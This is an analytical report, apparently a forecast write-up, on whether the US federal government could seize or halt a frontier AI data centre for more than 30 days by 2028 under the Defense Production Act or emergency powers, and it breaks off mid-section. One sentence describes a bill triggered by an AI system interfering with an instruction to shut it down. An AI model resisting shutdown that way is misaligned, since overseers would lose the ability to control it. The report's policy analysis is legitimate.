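# Would the US government seize or halt a frontier AI data centre for more than 30 days by 2028?

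## The question and the background it needs

The question is whether, by 2028, the US federal government will take control of a frontier AI data centre, or stop one from running, for more than 30 days under the Defense Production Act (DPA) or emergency powers. A frontier AI data centre is a site whose chips train or run one of the most capable current AI models. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Emergency powers are statutory powers that become available only when the president declares or finds an emergency, a threat of war or a war. Either a seizure or a halt would count. In a seizure, the government takes possession or operating control of the facility from its owner or operator. In a halt, the owner keeps the building and the machines, but a binding government order stops the AI work.

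People ask this question because the strongest AI depends on compute, the chips and chip time needed to train and run it, and a few American companies hold most of the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The federal government also threatened or restricted Anthropic, one of the leading developers, more than once in 2026.

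However, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Closing one site could therefore hurt one developer badly while leaving most of the world's AI chips running.

### What a frontier AI data centre is

AI data centres are used for both training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the model to answer users. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as a single data centre if they are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), share a chip owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI, so a campus of eight halls can count as one data centre.

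The eight halls are real. They stand on the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses as the flagship of its Stargate building programme. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the computing equipment there can draw 824 megawatts (MW), the capital cost is $31.2 billion, and the chips equal about 1.02 million Nvidia H100s. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The H100 is an older AI chip used as a standard unit of computing capacity. To convert newer chips to H100s, Epoch divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Land clearing at Abilene began in May 2024, and the first hall was running about sixteen months later.

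Outsiders have to infer much of this from satellite images, permits and remarks on earnings calls. In September 2026 Oracle confirmed that six of the eight halls at Abilene, with 618 MW, had been handed over to its customer. Epoch's figure for the last two is based on how long the earlier halls took. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Two power figures for the same site can also differ and both be correct, because Epoch counts only the computing equipment. For a site like this one, it usually allows another 40% for cooling and other loads, which would bring Abilene to about 1.15 GW, close to the 1.2 GW its developer announced.

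Amazon has built a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists its power as 1,037 MW, its computing capacity as equivalent to 818,000 H100s, and its cost as $39.3 billion. The campus draws more power than the Abilene site but does less computing, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the recent Nvidia chips at Abilene. Fourteen more buildings should nearly double the campus's power by March 2028 and bring its cost to about $73 billion.

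The group of frontier sites changes quickly, and a site that belongs to it today may be ordinary by the deadline. In early November 2026 Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first in the world by power. Its current list is topped by Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100-equivalents and is owned by SpaceXAI, the AI developer inside Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Epoch, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If that held for another 13 months, the largest site at the start of 2028 would have more than three times the compute of today's largest. Planned construction suggests slightly slower growth. The largest planned site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have less than twice the power of Colossus 2 when complete in 2028, although newer chips will deliver more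 compute per watt.

### Who owns, runs and supplies one

A government order to seize or halt a large AI data centre could be addressed to any of several parties. The AI developer trains the model and decides what runs. The chip owner, usually a cloud company, rents out time on the machines. A landlord owns or operates the building, including its cooling and security, and a separate supplier may provide the power. At some sites one company fills most of these roles, as Google and Meta largely do for their own AI laboratories. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud partners that own virtually all of the compute they use.

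At Abilene, use, ownership and operation are divided among several companies. OpenAI uses the chips, which Oracle owns. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the halls. When it announced the first two, Crusoe (2024) described itself as their designer, builder and operator, with a single large tenant on a long lease. Data Center Dynamics identified the tenant, from earlier reports, as Oracle. Crusoe financed the buildings through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to its announcement that the project had grown to eight halls and $15 billion (Crusoe, 2025). The halls stand on a campus belonging to another company, Lancium, which is jointly responsible with Crusoe for the power supply, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. The electricity comes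 partly from on-site gas plant and partly from the Texas grid, including local wind, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

The effect of an order therefore depends on who receives it. If the government told OpenAI to stop, OpenAI's models would no longer run at Abilene, but Oracle could still rent the chips there, equivalent to a million H100s, to another customer. An order to Oracle would shut OpenAI out of the site, though OpenAI could try to move the work to machines it rents from Microsoft or CoreWeave, if they had room. If officials took over the buildings, they would displace Crusoe and take charge of Oracle's property. Cutting the grid connection might not shut the site down while the gas plant kept running.

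According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, outside investors or the site's developer hold a share of some AI compute, often through a company set up for that purpose, and a technology firm may pledge a data centre it wholly owns as collateral for debt. Lenders and fund investors may therefore have as much to lose from a 30-day closure as the company behind the model.

Memphis adds a complication because the developers there are rivals. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, an older site near Colossus 2, and trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic has had the use of all the site's capacity since a deal in May 2026. Quartz (2026) put that capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW. In August 2026, the users of Colossus 2 were SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* places the gas turbines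 that power the site just across the state line in Mississippi. A president who closed Colossus 2 to stop Anthropic's work there would also close it to SpaceXAI, Musk's company.

The reverse problem arises when one developer's work is spread across many sites. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's set of data centres for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that the project's million chips were in three states. Seizing the New Carlisle campus would remove a large part of Anthropic's compute but leave the rest running.

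Data centre operators appeal to regulators because they are few and easy to find. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier proposal that operators act as go-betweens for governments, keeping records of who uses the chips, checking what AI companies say about their use, and enforcing rules. Its data cover only sites abroad, where jurisdiction is harder to establish, and leave out American sites because US jurisdiction over them is clear. But clear jurisdiction does not settle which American law would support a particular order.

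### The Defense Production Act and national emergencies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Roughly, it lets the president tell companies whose orders to fill first, direct scarce goods and facilities towards national defence, and use public money to support production that the country lacks. Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* mentions uses ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. In June 2026 President Trump used the Act to rebuild weapon stocks depleted by the conflict with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). In October he invoked it to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).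 All these uses pushed industry to make or deliver more of something. Ordering a data centre to serve the Pentagon ahead of its other customers would fit that pattern, but ordering it to shut down would be a much more unusual use of the Act.

Declaring a national emergency lets the president use only the standby powers that the declaration names. Congress has placed more than a hundred such powers in separate statutes, on subjects from shipping to foreign assets. The president declares an emergency by signing a document, with no prior vote in Congress. It lapses after a year unless renewed, but presidents routinely renew most emergencies, so dozens run at once, most of them as the basis for sanctions on foreigners. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote. The reach of any order still depends on the wording of the statute behind it, and some of the stronger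 powers also require a war or a threat of war. The DPA's main powers need no declared emergency, which is one reason to treat the two routes separately.

### The time left

"By 2028" has two readings. The main one is before 1 January 2028, about 13 months from 6 December 2026, and the looser one is by the end of 2028, about 25 months from that date. The measure has to last more than 30 days within the period, so it must begin by the end of November 2027 on the main reading, which is a little under 12 months away, or by the end of November 2028 on the looser one, a little under 24 months away.

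Both periods fall within the presidential term that ends in January 2029, so the forecast is largely about one administration. The longer period includes the 2028 election campaign and the first weeks after the vote. Congress will change sooner, when Democrats take over the House on 3 January 2027 with Hakeem Jeffries as the presumptive speaker (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

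The DPA is one of the two legal routes, and most of its powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Congress set that date in a stopgap funding law, which adopted the wording of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) and became law at the start of September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would renew the DPA for five years. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began moving a year-end package of spending and defence legislation, but the parties had not yet agreed on its contents.

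Judging by its record, Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years. A lapse as short as the recent one, in October and November 2025, would hardly matter to a forecast of this length. The other lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991. One that long, starting now, would cover most of the first period and leave a president who wanted to act before 2028 relying mainly on emergency powers.

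## What would count as a seizure or a halt

The answer is yes only if a single event meets five conditions: a federal body acts, its target is a frontier AI data centre, the act is a seizure or a halt, the legal authority comes from the DPA or emergency powers, and the measure stays in force for more than 30 days. An export-control order that the Commerce Department issued in June 2026 would not count. It barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), full access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. The order was a federal act, but it restricted access to models, closed no data centre and ended within 30 days.

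### The five conditions

The federal actor can be the president, a department or agency, the armed forces, or anyone carrying out their binding instructions. States, counties and cities do not count, although the Manifold forecasting question *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* includes state governments in "US government". Federal judges are a harder case. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI* (Terrill, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that data centres were operating illegally and causing pollution. The Justice Department argued that national security required the data centres. If the plaintiffs won and a judge closed the site, part of the federal government would have shut it against the wishes of the executive branch. Such a closure should not count, and it would fail on legal authority anyway.

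A data centre counts as frontier here if it is among the ten largest operating AI data centres in the United States, measured in H100-equivalents on the day the order takes effect, and one of the five developers with the most compute is using it. The definition uses a rank because these sites are growing so quickly that a fixed amount of compute would soon be out of date. Some readers will think ten sites is too many, and others will want to include older sites on which a developer still depends. A campus counts as one data centre, so an order closing one of Abilene's eight halls would affect only part of the data centre.

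A seizure occurs when the government takes the legal power to decide what the chips compute, even if officials never occupy the building and the managers keep their jobs but answer to federal officials. An ordinary priority order is neither a seizure nor a halt, since the company goes on running its machines and serves the government first. Lawfare describes such orders as the "workhorse" of the Defense Production Act (DPA), in regular use for defence procurement, including software and IT services. But an order that let the Pentagon claim nine-tenths of a site's chips would start to look like control, because the company would no longer decide what most of them ran. The government's motive does not matter, so a shutdown to save electricity would count as much as one to stop a dangerous model.

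To count, a seizure or halt must rest on the DPA or an emergency power. The text of the order will usually settle this. But as Perez notes, the June directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. In a case like that, the best evidence is the statute the government relies on in court. Readers will disagree about whether a law counts as an emergency power if it lets a cabinet secretary act in an emergency without a presidential finding, as the Federal Power Act does. Another such law would be the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House in July and Congress has not passed. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after finding, for example, that an AI system had interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

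The count starts on the day after the order takes effect and must reach 31 full days before the deadline. Only the actual length matters, so a 90-day order that the government withdraws after ten days would not qualify. Back-to-back orders with no gap count as one. The count depends on whether the machines are running as well as whether the order is in force, because a shutdown may end gradually. Anthropic's users regained access in stages in June, and a data centre could reopen hall by hall while the original order remained in force.

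### How officials would carry out a halt

The simplest method is to order the company that operates the site to stop. Under the Commerce Department's rules for DPA allocation orders, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, a directive can require a firm to stop or reduce production, prohibit the use of particular facilities, or divert them to another purpose. The Act's definition of "facilities", in govinfo's *War and National Defense*, covers all types of buildings, with exceptions such as farms and churches, and the services relating to their use. Whether the statute would support closing an AI data centre is a separate legal question, but the form of a directive suits a halt because it must describe the required action in detail and give start and end dates. The operator would then save the work in progress, end the running jobs and power down the servers, while keeping cooling and security going.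 Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward so long as they are confined to data centres.

Officials who wanted to shut off a data centre's chips by cutting the electricity would have to stop its backup supply as well as its grid supply. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data centre industry, lists batteries and diesel generators among the standard defences against a grid failure, and some sites, such as Abilene, also have gas plants.

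The government already issues emergency orders that affect data centres' power, but their aim has been the opposite of a halt. An order in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) let PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, direct backup generators at data centres and other large customers to run, as a last resort, from 26 to 31 January. The department issued another for 18 to 20 May. In its request that month, quoted in E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, PJM sought to make data centres with their own generators rely on them, so the sites would leave the grid and carry on computing. An order that PJM requested in late June is addressed to the backup generators as well as to PJM, according to the Department of Energy, so it applies directly to equipment on the site. The American Public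 Power Association (2026) reported one more that ran from 1 to 8 September, and Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, described a similar order in October. The orders with known dates lasted about a week at most.

Disconnecting the site's outside network would cut off users, but a training run whose data is already in the building could continue. Officials could instead limit the links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which small groups of chips keep fast connections among themselves but have only very slow ones to the rest. The chips stay on and large training runs remain possible, but the runs take far longer and the developer loses much of the chips' value. That would be a serious restriction, though hard to call a halt.

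Finally, officials could give orders to the developer, as Lieu's bill would allow. The bill would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Possible orders include stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. The distinction matters because if the government banned a training run and the developer switched the same chips to answering users, the data centre would be as busy as before.

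AI work can also move. Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume, so a run that stops in Indiana can restart in another state if enough suitable chips are free. Inference is easier to move because the developer can send users' requests to another site. Perez notes that, in general, stopping an activity at one place may leave it running elsewhere. An order closing New Carlisle would satisfy the halt condition even if Anthropic lost only a few days of work. By contrast, an order telling Anthropic to stop all training could idle buildings in several states without naming any of them, or idle none if the chips' owners found other customers.

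### Strict and loose criteria

Most existing forecasting questions are about companies, so they don't supply a ready-made rule for data centres. The prediction market Kalshi's question, reproduced in PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), depends on whether the government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is similar. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* requires direct management or the power to override the company's leaders, and excludes ordinary regulation. If the government halted the Abilene data centre for two months but left Oracle in possession, all three questions could still resolve no. A federal takeover of a small AI firm with no large data centre could resolve the Kalshi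 question yes and this one no.

The strict criteria below closely follow the question's wording. The loose criteria also include other events that many people would call a seizure or a halt. Either set can be used with either deadline.

| Condition | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal actor | The president or an executive agency issues a binding order | Also counts a company's agreement to stop after officials explicitly threaten such an order |
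| Frontier data centre | One of the ten largest operating US sites, in use by one of the five developers with the most compute | Also counts several sites serving one such developer, if together they match the tenth-largest site |
| Seizure or halt | The government takes control of, or stops, at least 90% of the AI compute | At least half |
| Legal authority | The DPA, or a power that opens on a presidential finding of emergency, threat of war or war | Also counts a power that opens when an agency head finds an emergency |
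| More than 30 days | 31 full days in a row | 31 full days in total under the same order or its renewals |
| Evidence | A published order, court record or company filing, within a month of the deadline | Also counts independent reports by two established news organisations, within a year |

The percentages are judgements, and a reader could reasonably choose different ones. The one-month limit on evidence is similar to the rule in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which allows up to 30 extra days for an unclear case and then resolves it as no.

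### Hard cases

| Case | Strict | Loose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company withdraws a model under a federal order, but its data centre keeps running | No | No | The chips remain free to run other models |
| A priority order takes 40% of a site's compute | No | No | The company still runs the site, and 40% is less than half |
| A company agrees to pause a site under threat | No | Yes, if officials threatened to use the DPA or an emergency power | There is no binding order, but the threat of one stopped the work |
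| A grid operator cuts a site's power | No | Only if a federal emergency order requires it and half the compute stays off for 31 days | A grid operator acting alone is not a federal actor, and backup power may keep the chips on |
| Federal agents seize chips under a criminal warrant | No | No | The authority comes from criminal law |
| A state or local government imposes a moratorium | No | No | The actor is not federal |
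| The federal government buys an equity stake | No | No | Shares alone do not give it possession or control of the site |
| A federal order stops construction | No | No | Halls already in operation keep running |
| A court blocks an order on day 20, and a higher court revives it on day 35 | Yes, if it lasts through day 66 | Yes, if it lasts through day 47 | The strict count restarts, while the loose count keeps the first 19 full days |
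| The government issues a secret order | Yes, once an official record or company filing confirms it in time | Yes, also on sufficient news reports | The event counts, but someone has to be able to establish it |
| The government orders a developer to stop one training run | Only if a listed site goes at least 90% idle | Only if enough compute goes idle across the developer's sites | The chips may switch to other work |

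Some of the cases marked "no" are close calls. Manifold's market on nationalisation treats federal ownership of more than 25% of a company's voting shares as one of several signs of "soft" nationalisation. A stake of that size could give the government influence over what a data centre does, but the company's managers would still control the machines. The priority order is the closest call. At 60% instead of 40%, it would pass the loose test even though nobody had entered the building or switched anything off.

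A secret order is possible because, according to the eCFR, the Commerce Department may send an allocation order directly to the firm instead of publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An order that closed a frontier site would be hard to keep secret for a month, since the chip owner, the landlord, the lenders and the developer's customers would all notice. A secret seizure that kept the chips running would be easier to hide and might go undetected under either set of criteria.

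The two sets of criteria therefore give different answers on five of the hard cases: the pause under threat, the power cut under a federal order, the interrupted order, the secret order and the order to a developer. The pause under threat probably matters most. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed a model release at the government's request, complying under protest, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. That delay would not count under either set, because it closed no data centre and, by Perez's account, officials had not threatened to use the DPA. But it shows that a leading developer may give way without a binding order. If a president wanted a site stopped and its operator expected to lose in the end, they might well settle by agreement, and the strict criteria would not count the resulting halt.

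## What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally had seven titles, three of which remain, according to the Congressional Research Service. Title I lets the president give companies orders, Title III lets the government give them money, and Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. An administration that used the DPA to take over or shut down a data centre would almost certainly rely on Title I.

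### Orders under Title I

The central provision, section 101(a) (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)), lets the president issue a priority order, also called a rated order, which requires a company to perform a defence contract before its other work. The president can also require any company capable of the work to accept such a contract. The section also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms and to whatever extent the president thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence.

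Priority orders are routine, but the allocation power is largely untested. Rozenshtein (2026) discusses it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He draws on James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents had barely used the power since the Korean War and describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein's examples of its use are the rationing of aluminium and copper during that war and the redirection of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

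Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions on Title I generally, but the statute ties them to control of a whole market. The president would need them to ration every advanced AI chip in the country, but probably not to issue an order to one campus.

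Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime under section 103, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, but few executives would risk a conviction. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and go straight to court, according to Rozenshtein.

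The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid (50 U.S.C. 4557). If Oracle cut OpenAI off at Abilene because of such an order, OpenAI would struggle to recover its losses from Oracle. The owner of the chips may therefore have much less reason to resist an order than the developer using them.

Companies can refuse some rated orders. Under a Commerce Department rule, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a firm may turn down an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", as Rozenshtein quotes it. It may also refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds in a particular case, and the company would then have to argue from the statute itself.

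### Money, information and the lapsed power to requisition

Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, and is the part of the Act that recent administrations have used most visibly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding for a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government could use such funding to buy a lot of compute or help build new data halls, but Title III does not let it force a company to sell.

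Title VII lets the government demand information from businesses and make voluntary agreements with them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used the information power to make developers report on their training runs, safety testing and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a company like Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but also helps the company, because filing reports is a much smaller demand than handing over machines. Information gathered under Title VII could still help officials prepare an order by showing them what each site was running.

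Title II of the 1950 Act let the president requisition property needed for defence in return for compensation, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Congressional Research Service lists only Titles I, III and VII as still in existence. A president can therefore no longer use the DPA simply to take possession of the Abilene campus. Officials would have to achieve the equivalent through contracts and allocation orders, and Oracle would still own the chips.

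Companies can also argue that, because Congress wrote a separate title for taking property and then let it lapse, a court should hesitate to read the same power into the phrase "allocate facilities". The government could answer that deciding who uses a facility was always different from taking possession of it, and that Congress left the first power in place. That answer works well as long as the owner keeps running the site.

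### Serving the government first

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order with Oracle for a tenth of the chips at Abilene. The government would clearly have the stronger case, because Oracle already rents out chip time and the Act lets a defence order go ahead of other customers. Oracle could object if the Pentagon refused to pay its normal price or wanted something Oracle does not provide, such as a specially secured hall for secret work, but it would have very few other grounds. An order of this size would be neither a seizure nor a halt.

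The dispute is harder when the government orders the developer to supply something different from what it sells. In February the Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, without the contract terms that barred its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Rozenshtein, the government would likely argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the model and its weights would not change. He says Anthropic would likely answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them.

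The label matters because it is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand a product that a company doesn't already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does. Baker thinks the text does not go that far, and that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. The major questions doctrine, under which courts distrust sweeping claims of authority based on vague statutes, also supports this narrower reading. Bullock thinks neither side's argument over the contract terms is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

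The government would have a weaker case for forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. But officials could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. However, the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which contains no express power to compel production, so the government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA.

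Most of this argument doesn't apply when the government wants compute instead of a model. Amazon and Oracle sell chip time, and an hour on a chip is the same product whoever buys it. A company that used its chips only for its own models would have a stronger objection, because renting out chips is not a service it performs. SpaceXAI could hardly make that objection about Colossus 1, because Anthropic has the use of the whole site.

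### All the compute for 60 days

Suppose the order covers every chip at Abilene for 60 days, perhaps to train a military model or to search critical software for flaws during a wave of cyberattacks. The government would argue that it is ordering the same product in a larger quantity. Section 101(a) does not limit the size of a rated order, and the allocation power covers facilities as well as goods. The Commerce Department's rules also provide for a set-aside, which requires a firm to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. The government would pay for the computing time, and Oracle and Crusoe would keep running the site.

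Oracle's best reply is that an order for everything is in effect a requisition. It could add that the Commerce Department's stated policy is against such an order. Under that policy, officials should allocate only when supply is too short for priority orders to meet defence needs, or when priority orders would severely disrupt the wider economy for a long time. They should also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. Oracle would ask why the government needs all of Abilene when it could take a tenth of each of ten sites.

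Oracle's objection has a good answer for large training runs, which work best on chips with fast connections between them. Chips split among ten states are a poor substitute for one campus. The objection is strong for jobs such as running many copies of a finished model, because those chips could be almost anywhere.

On balance, the government has the better argument if it has a genuine defence use for the chips and lets the operators keep running the data centre. Its case weakens quickly if officials take over operations or cannot explain what the compute is for. The order would then look much like the requisitions that Congress stopped authorising in 1953.

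This demand matters to the forecast because an order that let the government decide for 31 days how at least 90% of a frontier site's compute was used would meet the strict test for a seizure. The DPA's most defensible way to a yes is therefore a very large customer order, which could be filled with every machine still running and no federal officials on site.

### Switching the site off

A shutdown order would depend on whether the power to "allocate facilities" includes the power to stop their use. The government has a respectable textual argument that a president who may allocate facilities to whatever extent seems necessary might allocate none to a particular use. The Commerce Department already interprets its power this way, at least in form, since its rules let a directive stop production or prohibit the use of a facility. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting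 critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that halting a model capable of attacking power grids promotes national defence. They could also cite the government's wartime closure of gold mines under an allocation law with very similar wording.

The company would reply that allocating something means distributing it. A directive to stop making one item makes sense in an allocation system because it frees materials, workers or machines for something else. The government closed the gold mines because it wanted their miners and equipment for other metals. If officials switched off Abilene because they feared the model running there, the chips would sit idle and nobody would receive anything. The Commerce Department's policy on shortages would also be a poor fit, because the shutdown would be a response to danger rather than to a lack of compute.

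Baker's argument about new products also applies here. If Congress had meant a law about defence supply to let the president close a business for being dangerous, it would probably have said so. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the July bill that would create a shutdown power, is evidence that he sees a gap in current law, but only mild evidence, because members of Congress often propose powers that the executive branch thinks it already has.

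The company's reading is stronger when the only purpose is to stop the AI, but the government has a much better case if the shutdown really would free something scarce. If officials moved Abilene's chips to a military site, or diverted its electricity to weapons plants during a shortage, they would be allocating resources in the ordinary sense of the word, and the data centre would still stop running.

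Officials might be tempted to present a safety shutdown as an allocation by reserving all of a site's capacity for future defence orders and then placing none. This would look more proper on paper than a direct order to switch off, but a judge would want to know what orders the capacity was reserved for, and the government would need a good answer once the site had been idle for a month.

### When the Act expires

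All of these powers depend on section 101, which is one of the provisions that expire. The protection for companies that comply and the section on voluntary agreements do not expire. If Title I lapsed, officials could still negotiate with the industry under the Act, but they could no longer threaten it with new Title I orders.

Congress used to renew the DPA for years at a time. The renewal it passed in 2018 lasted until the end of September 2025, and the Act then lapsed briefly. A funding law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 the annual defence authorisation act extended it to 30 September 2026.

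The stopgap law of September 2026 postponed the Act's expiry again. Section 2004, a single sentence in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the Act's expiry clause and adds no limits or powers. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Title I was therefore still in force on 6 December 2026, with five days left. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators ended that weekend without a deal on the year-end package.

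The Act's short extensions make a long order hard to plan. A 60-day order that took effect on 6 December would run for about eight weeks after the current expiry date. The Act preserves contracts and other obligations that the government entered into before the expiry date, which would help the government enforce a rated order that Oracle had already accepted. It is much less clear whether a bare directive to keep a site closed would survive, and Oracle would argue that it did not.

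### What H.R. 7688 would change

Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the five-year renewal bill, H.R. 7688, in February 2026 with members of both parties. It would keep the Act in force until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but in mid-August the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate. An amendment to the annual defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) posted in June, contains some of the same changes.

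According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also restrict Title I to three situations: a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, and a public health emergency. But the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), places the new condition in section 101(b), beside the two findings, and that section concerns only control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the bill would still let a president send an order to a single data centre without any declared emergency.

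The literal reading seems better, though the committee may have intended something broader, and a company fighting an order would certainly say so. Even the broader reading would not be much of an obstacle, because a president can easily declare a national emergency. The order would have to address that emergency, so a company could usefully argue in a lawsuit that the two were unrelated, but this would not stop a president who had prepared.

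Some of the less prominent changes could matter more to a data centre. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary. A company with all its chips under order could then argue that half would have been enough. The bill would also limit control of a civilian market to one year, extendable by 180 days, though both periods are far longer than this forecast's 30-day threshold. The maximum fine for disobedience would rise to $100,000.

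One provision would let agencies waive or revise their own regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. If AI compute qualified, officials might set aside the refusal grounds in 15 C.F.R. 700.13, and a company could lose its easiest objections to a very large order for chip time. The waiver would not help the government order a shutdown, because a shutdown is not a procurement.

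## Which emergency and wartime powers reach a data centre

If the DPA lapsed, or if a court decided that the power to allocate facilities did not include closing them, a president could turn to older statutes that Congress wrote for wars, foreign threats and power shortages. Some are more direct than the DPA. Two let the government take possession of a plant, and another lets it close facilities outright. But Congress wrote these statutes with factories, telephone exchanges and power stations in mind, and their wording fits an AI data centre poorly.

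### Declaring a national emergency

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) does not define an emergency, and declaring one does not by itself give the president any power over property. The president must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, but can wait until a later executive order to name the statutes to be used. A president could therefore declare an AI emergency one month and invoke a power over data centres the next.

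The government might rely on the energy emergency that President Trump declared in January 2025. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) finds that agencies have used it in ways that depart from past practice and rest on weak legal ground. The emergency would be a poor basis for an order about a dangerous model, but it could more plausibly support an order to save electricity.

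The president only has to give notice in the 90 days before an emergency's anniversary to renew it for another year. Since 1985, the president has also been able to veto a vote by Congress to end one. Before then, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. The U.S. Code records that Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution.

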